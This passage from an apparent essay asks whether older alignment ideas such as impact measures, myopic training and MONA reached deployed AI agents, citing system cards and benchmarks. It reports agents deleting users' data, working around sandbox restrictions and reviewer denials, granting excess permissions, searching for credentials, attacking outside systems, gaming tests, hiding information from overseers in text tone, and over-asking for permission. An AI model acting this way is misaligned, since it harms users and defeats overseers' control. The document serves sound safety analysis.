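The scores don't clearly show how much the training helped. The score rose by 0.05 from GPT-5.1-Codex to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, hardly more than the 0.04 gain between the two models before it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the same training for the next model, which scored only 0.01 higher.

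The largest gain coincided with a new prompt telling the agent to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports this addition and again describes the simulated user. The 0.88 figure for this model comes from OwnYourAI, a website that reproduces the results.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had prompted earlier models to be extra cautious in testing and deployment. For GPT-5.6 it relied on training instead, hoping to keep the agent cautious while making it more autonomous. In tests that deliberately put users' work in the agent's way, the flagship model, Sol, scored 0.83, and the smaller Terra and Luna scored 0.81 and 0.73. Because of this setup, the scores are weak evidence of how often agents destroy data in ordinary use.

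OpenAI also reported how often the models both preserved the user's data and completed the task correctly. Sol and GPT-5.5 each had a combined score of 0.44, which means that only about 53 percent of the runs in which Sol overwrote nothing ended with a correct result. The combined score is a better guide than the avoidance score to whether an agent can work carefully, because an agent that did nothing would score perfectly on avoidance and zero on the combined measure.

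Unlike the written rules, this training sets a baseline for measuring the agent's changes. OpenAI's reward protects the user's edits, so the baseline moves as the user works, much like the stepwise baseline in attainable utility preservation (AUP). A penalty for differences from the starting state would have encouraged Codex models to keep undoing those edits.

But the reward covers only one kind of damage, which OpenAI chose in advance. An agent could preserve every edit, give itself administrator access and delete an unrelated database, and still earn the full reward for preserving edits. AUP would penalize the new access and possibly the deletion. OpenAI's method is closer to listing bad effects one at a time. Learning to respect a user's edits may also make a model more careful with other data, but the reward doesn't require it.

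There is also little evidence that the training came from earlier alignment research. OpenAI cites no such research when it describes the training, and says it did the training because of behavior it had observed in its own models.

### Asking before acting

OpenAI also trains its models to follow a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when an agent must stop and get the user's approval, typically for purchases and certain messages. OpenAI can update its policy without retraining the model, and developers can supply their own. On tests of whether models asked for approval when they should, Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for other confirmations, about the same as GPT-5.5.

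OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lets readers compare the effect of these instructions with that of a newer model. OpenAI gave agents tasks in realistic workplace software, including email, web browsing and sales applications. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. The table shows how often agents caused outcomes they should have avoided.

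| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Disruption of a service | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

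Giving Sol written instructions reduced unauthorized transactions almost as much as replacing it with Astra did. The instructions did less to prevent leaks, and any change they made to Astra's leak rate could easily be due to chance. AUP would not have helped much with leaks either, because copying data to the wrong place hardly changes what the agent can do afterward.

A confirmation policy comes closer to limiting impact than a refusal policy, because it depends on what the agent is about to do as well as on what the user requested. But it is still a list of sensitive actions, so an agent following it might ask before a trivial purchase and not before an unusual action that isn't on the list. Asking too often is also a problem, and OpenAI has a test for agents that avoid work by asking for permission when the task is already clear.

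Anthropic tests for similar failures. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, has a section on "destructive or reckless actions in pursuit of user-assigned goals." In one test, the model works on simulated systems. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of the card, gives failure rates of 25.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2 percent for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 percent for Mythos Preview.

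A second test starts from real sessions in which a Claude model behaved destructively, such as by deleting files or stopping other people's jobs without permission. *Claude Code*, a page from the same site, explains that Anthropic cut each session off just before the destructive act and had Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 continue from there. Another language model judged whether the next action was destructive. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 whichever model had produced the original session. The test is harder than a fresh task because each session had already led one model to do damage. However, the results depend on the judging model's assessment because the test has no formula for damage.

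### Restricting what an agent can reach

A sandbox limits an agent's impact without relying on the agent's judgment. By default, Codex has no network access and can change files only in the user's working folder. In the cloud, it runs in an isolated environment on OpenAI's computers. On a user's machine, the operating system enforces the limits with features such as Seatbelt on Macs and seccomp on Linux.

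A sandbox is closer to the original hope for impact measures than any of the training is in one respect, because it applies to every action, so nobody has to list the harmful ones or explain what people value. But it doesn't compare outcomes. An agent can delete everything inside the permitted folder, yet it needs approval to make even a harmless improvement outside it. The technique also comes from computer security, which used it long before language models existed.

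Some users switch the sandbox off. In July 2026, several people reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files or emptied their databases. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes Matt Shumer, an investor who lost nearly all the files on his Mac and acknowledged giving the agent full access. In *The Agentic Blast Radius*, a post on a developer's blog, Vaughan (2026) found that every reported deletion happened in full-access mode with no sandbox. OpenAI attributed such deletions to an honest mistake, in which the model tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder instead. A sandbox would prevent that kind of slip, while better judgment about what users want might not.

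OpenAI originally blocked all network access for Codex in the cloud, then let users turn it on because agents often need to download software. Access stayed off by default, but each user now decides whether the protection is worth the inconvenience.

Companies use other models to review agents' actions, as a middle option between full access and a strict sandbox. In Codex, the Auto-review feature has a second model check certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. If a command is blocked, the agent receives an instruction not to try anything similar. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions as it works. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), this system can pause or end a task if the agent makes destructive changes that nobody requested. Anthropic includes safeguards in the auto mode of Claude Code, its coding agent,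 and has said that they would have added a layer of defense in several incidents during cybersecurity tests.

Blocking an agent's unsafe actions doesn't ensure that it can finish the task safely. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, acting as customer service agents for an airline and a retailer. It compared agents that called tools directly, agents that also planned ahead, and agents whose actions had to pass a policy check. The check intercepted up to 94 percent of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks without a violation.

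Agents rarely recovered after an action was blocked. GPT-OSS-20B recovered 21 percent of the time on simpler tasks and almost never on complicated retail tasks. Many of the tasks that agents completed were done unsafely, mainly because the models made up customer identifiers to get past a required identity check. The safety checks also made conversations longer and used more compute. Larger models would probably recover more often, so these percentages are a poor guide to frontier agents, but blocking a frontier agent's bad action still doesn't ensure that it finds a good one.

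OpenAI's own test of Auto-review leaves the same question open. Each run began just after the reviewer denied a request. Sol tried to get around the denial in 5 percent of runs at its highest reasoning effort, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. But an agent passed the test whether it found a safer alternative or gave up. An AUP agent, by contrast, could choose the safer alternative without first having an action blocked.

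### Measuring harm against a baseline

Some research scores language-model agents on harm relative to a baseline. Pan's dissertation, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (2026), includes Machiavelli, a benchmark of text-based adventure games. Labels on 572,322 scenes record, among other things, how well off everyone affected is and how much physical, financial or social impact the player's character has. For each type of harm, an agent's score is its total for that harm as a percentage of the average total over 1,000 random playthroughs. For example, a score of 91 for killing means the agent killed 91 percent as often as random play did on average.

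This score resembles an impact measure, but it compares agents with random play instead of with doing nothing, and it evaluates them after the game instead of guiding their next action. Machiavelli also depends on judgment, because GPT-4 labeled the scenes. A designer could combine the approaches by having a language model estimate the damage each possible action would do and penalizing the agent accordingly. The 2026 method for adjusting AUP's weight λ could in principle use such estimates.

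The training that OpenAI describes for Codex and Astra does not calculate a general measure of impact. The Codex reward checks whether the user's edits survive, and the other tests record violations that OpenAI defined or that a model identified. During an ordinary task, the agent has no score for its total impact. Only the concern behind impact measures and a few comparisons for particular kinds of damage have carried over.

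### Can a capable model do without the formula?

A defender of the current approach could argue that the formula is no longer needed. A capable language model has learned from human writing which changes matter, so it can recognize that deleting a temporary file is harmless but deleting the only copy of an invoice is not. It can also delete old photos when the user wants them gone, which AUP would penalize. On this view, a model can recognize side effects without a compact definition of them, just as it can recognize cats without a compact definition of "cat".

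The results for Astra and Mythos Preview partly support this argument. OpenAI also tested how agents respond to a warning or an access restriction in the middle of a task. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for a way around the restriction in 64 percent of runs, compared with 19 percent for Astra. OpenAI built this test and the Auto-review test after it finished training Astra, so the improvement can't come from training on them.

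But OpenAI found that Sol, a newer model, went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5, and suspects this was partly because Sol was more persistent. In one case, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it deleted data on three others without asking, and later acknowledged that unsaved work might be lost. Pan had found a related pattern in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which took more unsafe actions as they tried to get around more errors.

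A model may also recognize that an action is wrong and take it anyway. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals." Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This is a serious problem for the argument from judgment, which depends on models avoiding the harmful side effects they can identify.

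The remaining failures involve excessive access more often than destroyed data, at least in the examples OpenAI has published. The company had both models continue 54,218 past coding tasks in simulation and used a monitor to flag behavior that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times, or about once in 1,600 tasks for Astra. In each of OpenAI's four examples, Astra took or granted more authority than it had permission for. One user asked for an hourly helper to fix failing code checks, and Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off the approval requirement for its actions.

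Companies have made clear progress against destructive actions, but they have less fully adopted the other half of Turner's concern, that agents should not acquire power they don't need. Astra was flagged for searching for credentials more often than Sol was.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, interprets the gains more harshly, attributing them to a "whack-a-mole approach to safety training" that leaves the underlying problem in place. Part of its evidence is the claim that less severe flags were almost equally common in the two models, but OpenAI reports them in 13.6 percent of tasks for Astra and 19.5 percent for Sol. The broader worry that the underlying problem remains is harder to dismiss, because Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where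 either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol.

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had acted against outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic then raised its estimate of the risk of misaligned models causing catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low," citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures. It considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out an attack.

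The UK AI Security Institute tested how much a clear instruction helps by giving Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access appeared to be available by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled out internet access. These rates may not apply to real systems, because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. The explicit limit prevented most of the attacks, but somebody had to anticipate the danger to write it, and impact measures were meant to protect people from dangers they had not anticipated.

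## How much do these judgments change the adoption record?

No deployed technique passes all five tests of adoption, so how many count as adopted depends on which tests one requires. The table gives a verdict and a short reason for each.

| Technique (older idea) | Mechanism | Guarantee | Descent | Retention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling (quantilizer) | Yes: caps each answer's odds | Yes for single answers, but weak at large n | No known link | Unclear: also raises scores | Probably no difference: easy to reinvent |
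| KL penalty (quantilizer) | Partly: limits average drift | Only with bounded rewards and a strong penalty | No: came from control theory | No: several developers dropped it | Probably no difference: others had the method |
| Reward models (value learning) | Partly: learn from people but ignore uncertainty | No: give no built-in reason to ask | Yes: the 2017 work cites CIRL | Unclear: also improve products | Disputed: may have come sooner |
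| Refusal policies (impact measure) | No: judge the request | No: agents can refuse and still act | Little sign of any | Yes: kept despite lost helpfulness | Probably no difference: companies had other reasons |
| Side-effect rules (impact measure) | Partly: protect a few chosen things | Partly: fewer deletions, but unforeseen harms remain | Little sign of any | Unclear: users also want careful agents | Probably no difference: the failures were visible |

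Refusal policies are the technique that companies most clearly keep for safety, and they have the least in common with the older idea.

Best-of-n sampling, the closest match to a quantilizer, may stay in use longer than the KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026) drops the penalty but still uses rejection sampling, which draws many answers and keeps those that pass a check, to prepare examples for fine-tuning. The goal was better examples, so this is weak evidence about whether a company would keep the technique for safety.

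### Methods that also raise capability

Most of the "unclear" verdicts on retention arise because a technique helps both safety and performance. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often safety tests have the same problem in *Safetywashing*. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as safety progress.

They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into a capability score for each model. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability, with 1 for an identical order and −1 for the reverse. Two benchmarks of human preference, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62, compared with an average of 0.68 between the capability benchmarks themselves. A company that cared only about capability would therefore raise its preference scores anyway, and would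 have a reason to keep using reward models.

Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests) had correlations with capability between −0.28 and −0.43. More capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to trick, so a company that wants resistance has to work on it separately. This supports the "yes" for refusal policies, although companies also have legal and commercial reasons to avoid harmful answers.

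These correlations compare different models, so they can't isolate the effect of reward modeling on any one of them. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the relationships may have changed since. A technique's safety benefit is no less real if it also improves capability, but a company's continued use of such a technique is little evidence of what the company would give up for safety.

### Training on one reply at a time

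Myopia, which the LessWrong commenter also thought companies had adopted by accident, provides a new case for the five tests. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning learns to maximize the expected value of

r₀ + γ · r₁ + γ² · r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ is the reward for the next one, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Myopic training sets γ to 0, so only r₀ counts.

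Training a chatbot on single replies is myopic in this sense. The model gets no reward if its flattery would make a user friendlier three turns later, though it can still be rewarded for flattery that pleases the rater immediately.

A model might also care about later events despite myopic training. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post, distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, in which the agent itself cares only about the present episode. In its example, pressing a button earns 1 point now and loses 10 in the next episode. Myopic training rewards pressing the button, so an agent that holds back to avoid the later loss would be pursuing something beyond the current episode. The post says myopic training may produce myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it.

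### MONA, a deliberate version

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a training method around the idea in *MONA* (2025). The method combines myopic optimization with "non-myopic approval". At each step, an overseer predicts how useful the agent's action will be later, and the method adds this prediction to the immediate reward. The agent maximizes the total for that step alone. It can learn long plans only if the overseer can see why each step is a good idea.

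In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests each earn 0.9 for correctness, and the model's code then earns 0.5 on the thorough tests and 1 on the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards, which gives 1.4 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so it favors trivial tests. MONA scores the test-writing step on its own, so both kinds of tests earn 0.9 and it doesn't favor the trivial ones.

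Ordinary training and MONA used exactly the same rewards. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and got high measured rewards, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

In a second experiment, the model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. By design, nationality always predicted the right decision in the data, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 percent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it described an English applicant more negatively than a Welsh one, without mentioning nationality. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

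The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In one version, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result in place of the overseer's prediction. The model being trained learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the copy through the tone of its summary.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that, unlike an ordinary agent, a MONA agent has no incentive from its training to control later states or rewards. But MONA can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that prints the expected answers. It also gives up good strategies that no overseer would recognize in advance, like AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol. Farquhar and colleagues advise against training today's systems with MONA because of this drawback and because they consider the risks from those systems limited.

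A follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), tested approval learned from data in a small simulated world where an agent can block a camera to collect extra reward. The agents with learned approval did too little to earn the reward. They trained for less time than those in the original study, and more training could either make them more capable or bring the cheating back.

### Episodes are getting longer

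Researchers who work on conversation treat the short horizon as a defect. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) calls the usual approach "myopic reward maximization" and proposes comparing whole conversations instead. *CollabLLM* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants an engaging article. A model trained on single replies may write a good introduction and a good conclusion that don't fit together, though asking the user about tone would have helped more.

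Computing costs also kept episodes short. In *Long-MDR* (2026), a study of research agents that work with text and images, letting a weak model take many steps wasted computing on long, fruitless attempts. *Long-MDR* solved this partly by gradually raising the limit to 75 rounds of tool use. *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) similarly trained an agent in stages with increasingly long time limits.

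Frontier developers have made the same move. GLM-5's developers sample several complete attempts at each agent task and compare each attempt's reward with the group's average, so an early action gets credit for what happens at the end. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports agent training over as many as a million tokens. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes a model trained to prune its history when it runs out of room, so that it can keep working. The model worked on some internal test tasks for more than 24 hours, though OpenAI doesn't say how long its training episodes were.

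The LessWrong commenter counted a coding agent's whole task as one reply. The training is still myopic by that definition, but an episode can contain a day of work. Farquhar and colleagues say that a step should be too short for the agent to do unacceptable harm, and a day of unsupervised coding is long enough for the agent to do such harm.

Long episodes also allow strategies that the base model would almost never produce. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that a trained agent's individual actions were fairly ordinary for the base model, but whole successful sequences were not. Training increased the log-probability of such a sequence by up to about 228, which is a factor of about 10⁹⁹ if the logarithm is natural. These gains explain why developers want long episodes, and they come from the kind of multi-step learning that MONA restricts.

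Practice in ordinary chat is less clear. *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a mix of single prompts and longer dialogues, still with a KL penalty, but a model can train on long dialogues and get credit only for its latest reply.

Episode length may matter little for simple cheating. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), models trained on single replies learned some of the same tricks as models trained on whole conversations, such as asking several questions in one reply. In both cases, reward kept rising after performance on a separate benchmark had begun to fall.

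Training on single replies passes the mechanism test for chatbots and partly passes the guarantee test, since it removes one incentive to influence later turns. It fails on retention, because developers lengthened episodes once longer ones became useful. It appears to fail on descent and the counterfactual, since cost and the difficulty of assigning credit were reason enough to keep episodes short. The evidence for descent is much stronger for MONA, because Farquhar and colleagues cite Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents as having a similar aim. However, no company is known to use MONA for a frontier model.

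### Three ways to count

With myopia included, there are four older ideas and six deployed techniques. Three rules for counting adoptions give very different totals.

Under a lenient rule that accepts any resemblance, all four ideas count as adopted. Under a middle rule that requires either the same mechanism as the original idea or clear descent from it, three of the four count. Quantilization counts because of best-of-n sampling, value learning because of reward models, and myopia because of training on single replies, but impact limitation does not count. If we count techniques instead of ideas, three of six meet the middle rule, since the KL penalty, refusal policies and side-effect rules do not.

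Under a strict rule, a technique counts as adopted only if its guarantee survives and companies keep it for safety. No technique meets both conditions, so the adoption rate falls to zero.

The middle rule gives a 75 percent rate only because it accepts either the same mechanism or clear descent. If it required both, it would also give zero, because the techniques with a matching mechanism lack clear descent and reward models match only in part.

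These percentages don't estimate how often alignment ideas in general reach deployment, because people chose these four after noticing a resemblance. Adding ten proposals that don't count as adopted under any rule would reduce the lenient rate from 100 to 29 percent and the middle rate from 75 to 21 percent. The strict rate is also uncertain because the sample is so small. Even if the four ideas had been chosen at random, a true adoption rate as high as 53 percent would leave about a 1 in 20 chance that none of them was adopted.

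### How long adoption takes

Estimates of delay depend on the starting point and on what counts as adoption. ChatGPT's release in 2022 came 11 years after Dewey's paper on value learning, 6 after CIRL, 5 after the first large experiments with reward models, and 4 after Leike and colleagues' research plan. The 4-year figure mostly measures engineering time, because the plan followed a working system. The 11-year figure measures the time from theory to release, but ChatGPT lacked the uncertainty over utility functions that was central to Dewey's proposal. If that feature is considered essential, Dewey's idea has gone unadopted for 15 years.

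Quantilization has at least three possible adoption histories. If the KL penalty counts, adoption took 7 years, from Taylor's paper in 2015 to InstructGPT in 2022. If neither the penalty nor best-of-n sampling counts, quantilization still hasn't been adopted after 11 years. The third possibility is that it was adopted in 2022 and some developers later dropped it, in which case the record also needs an end date.

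Adoption looks faster than it is when the average excludes ideas that haven't been adopted yet. A hospital would similarly underestimate its average length of stay if it counted only patients who had gone home, because many of the slowest to recover would still be there. Statisticians call such unfinished waits censored, meaning that they know how long each has lasted so far but not how long it will last in total.

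A simple way to use that information is to divide the total years all the ideas have waited by the number of adoptions. This gives the average wait if an idea has the same chance of adoption every year. The calculation below counts waiting time from 2011 for value learning, 2014 for myopia, 2015 for quantilization, and 2017 for impact limitation, when Armstrong and Levinstein's paper appeared.

Under the middle rule, value learning took 11 years to be adopted and myopia took 8, both in 2022. Quantilization also took 8 years, if its adoption is dated to the use of best-of-n sampling in Meta's Llama 2 in 2023. These three average 9 years. Impact limitation has gone 9 years without being adopted, and including those years brings the total to 36 years for three adoptions, or 12 years per adoption. Under the lenient rule, all four ideas were adopted in 2022.

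| Rule | Ideas adopted | Average of finished waits | Average including unfinished waits | Chance of adoption within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 4 of 4 | 7.75 years | 7.75 years | 48% |
| Middle | 3 of 4 | 9 years | 12 years | 34% |
| Strict | 0 of 4 | None | Probably over 16 years | Probably under 27% |

Under the strict rule, there were no adoptions in 47 years of waiting, so we can only set a lower limit on the average wait. If the true average were shorter than about 16 years, the chance of seeing no adoptions would be less than 5 percent.

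Four hand-picked ideas can't support precise forecasts, and the chance of adoption clearly wasn't constant. General-purpose chatbots didn't exist in 2014, so no one could have adopted any of these ideas in one. The four lenient waits all end in the same year and differ only because the ideas began in different years, so they partly measure how long language models took to become useful. An idea published today doesn't face that delay. The first half of the work may also go faster than the averages suggest. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls hoping to finish a version of RLHF for language models in the first half of 2018, and his colleagues completed one in 2019.

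### What inflation costs

Counting adoptions too leniently credits theory with things engineers found independently. A funder who accepts the lenient count might conclude that alignment proposals nearly always reach deployment within about a decade, and fund more of them. But if engineers would have added the KL penalty anyway, its success is no evidence that paying for Taylor's paper changed how companies train models.

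The share of adoptions that depend on somebody having published the idea matters more to such a funder than the choice between the lenient and middle rules. If that share is one in ten, a new proposal has a 4.8 percent chance of changing practice within five years under the lenient rule and a 3.4 percent chance under the middle rule. If it is half, the chances are 24 and 17 percent. Changing the rule alters the estimate by a factor of 1.4, while changing the share from one in ten to half alters it by a factor of five.

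Overstating adoption can also take money away from theory. If a funder believes the KL penalty is quantilization, research on mild optimization will look finished, even though the usual penalty only loosely limits rare disasters. A company could make the same mistake in a safety argument by citing refusal training as a limit on the damage its agents can do.

Researchers have their own reasons to overstate how much their work contributes to safety. Ren and colleagues warn that applicants may describe capability research as safety research to appeal to grantmakers, and that people tend to label work as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. They also discuss the jangle fallacy, the mistake of thinking two things differ because they have different names. Someone who matches old ideas to current techniques too loosely makes the opposite mistake, treating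 two techniques as the same because one description fits both.

### What deflation costs

Alignment ideas can influence training through the people who work on them, so looking only for exact copies, such as a faithful version of CIRL in ChatGPT, misses part of the adoption record. Christiano wrote his first post on learning from human evaluations in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real human feedback in the first experiment instead of simulating it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving started a larger team to apply RLHF to language models, hoping to move beyond it to a method in which AI systems debate each other. Other members of that team later began putting the results into products.

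Older alignment work also influences training through its vocabulary. GLM-5's developers combine three kinds of reward partly because one of them is more open to "reward hacking." Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2016 paper on AI safety problems by Amodei and others for that term. Having a name for the failure probably made it easier to design against, though engineers would have noticed models exploiting the reward anyway.

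Influence through people is hard to verify and isn't always good for safety. One reader of Christiano's post estimated that ChatGPT, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of investment would have, and attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano replied that the conversational product and its easy access mattered much more. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. A funder who credits alignment research with RLHF should also consider how much that research contributed to the acceleration.

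Ren and colleagues are the most dismissive, calling alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research on machine learning safety. They find that several benchmarks inspired by safety concerns mostly measure capability. That is a good reason to distrust those benchmarks, but we can't tell from correlations between test scores whether a theoretical paper led someone to build a useful method years later. Ren and colleagues do accept that speculation can help identify ways AI might fail.

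A funder who used only the strict count would see no successes in 47 years of waiting and might stop supporting research with distant payoffs. This would save money on ideas that companies never adopt, but it would also remove support for people who may later build something different from what they first proposed. The funder would also miss easy opportunities, because an idea that companies have half adopted may need only a small change to recover its protection, as with χPO's one-line change to DPO.
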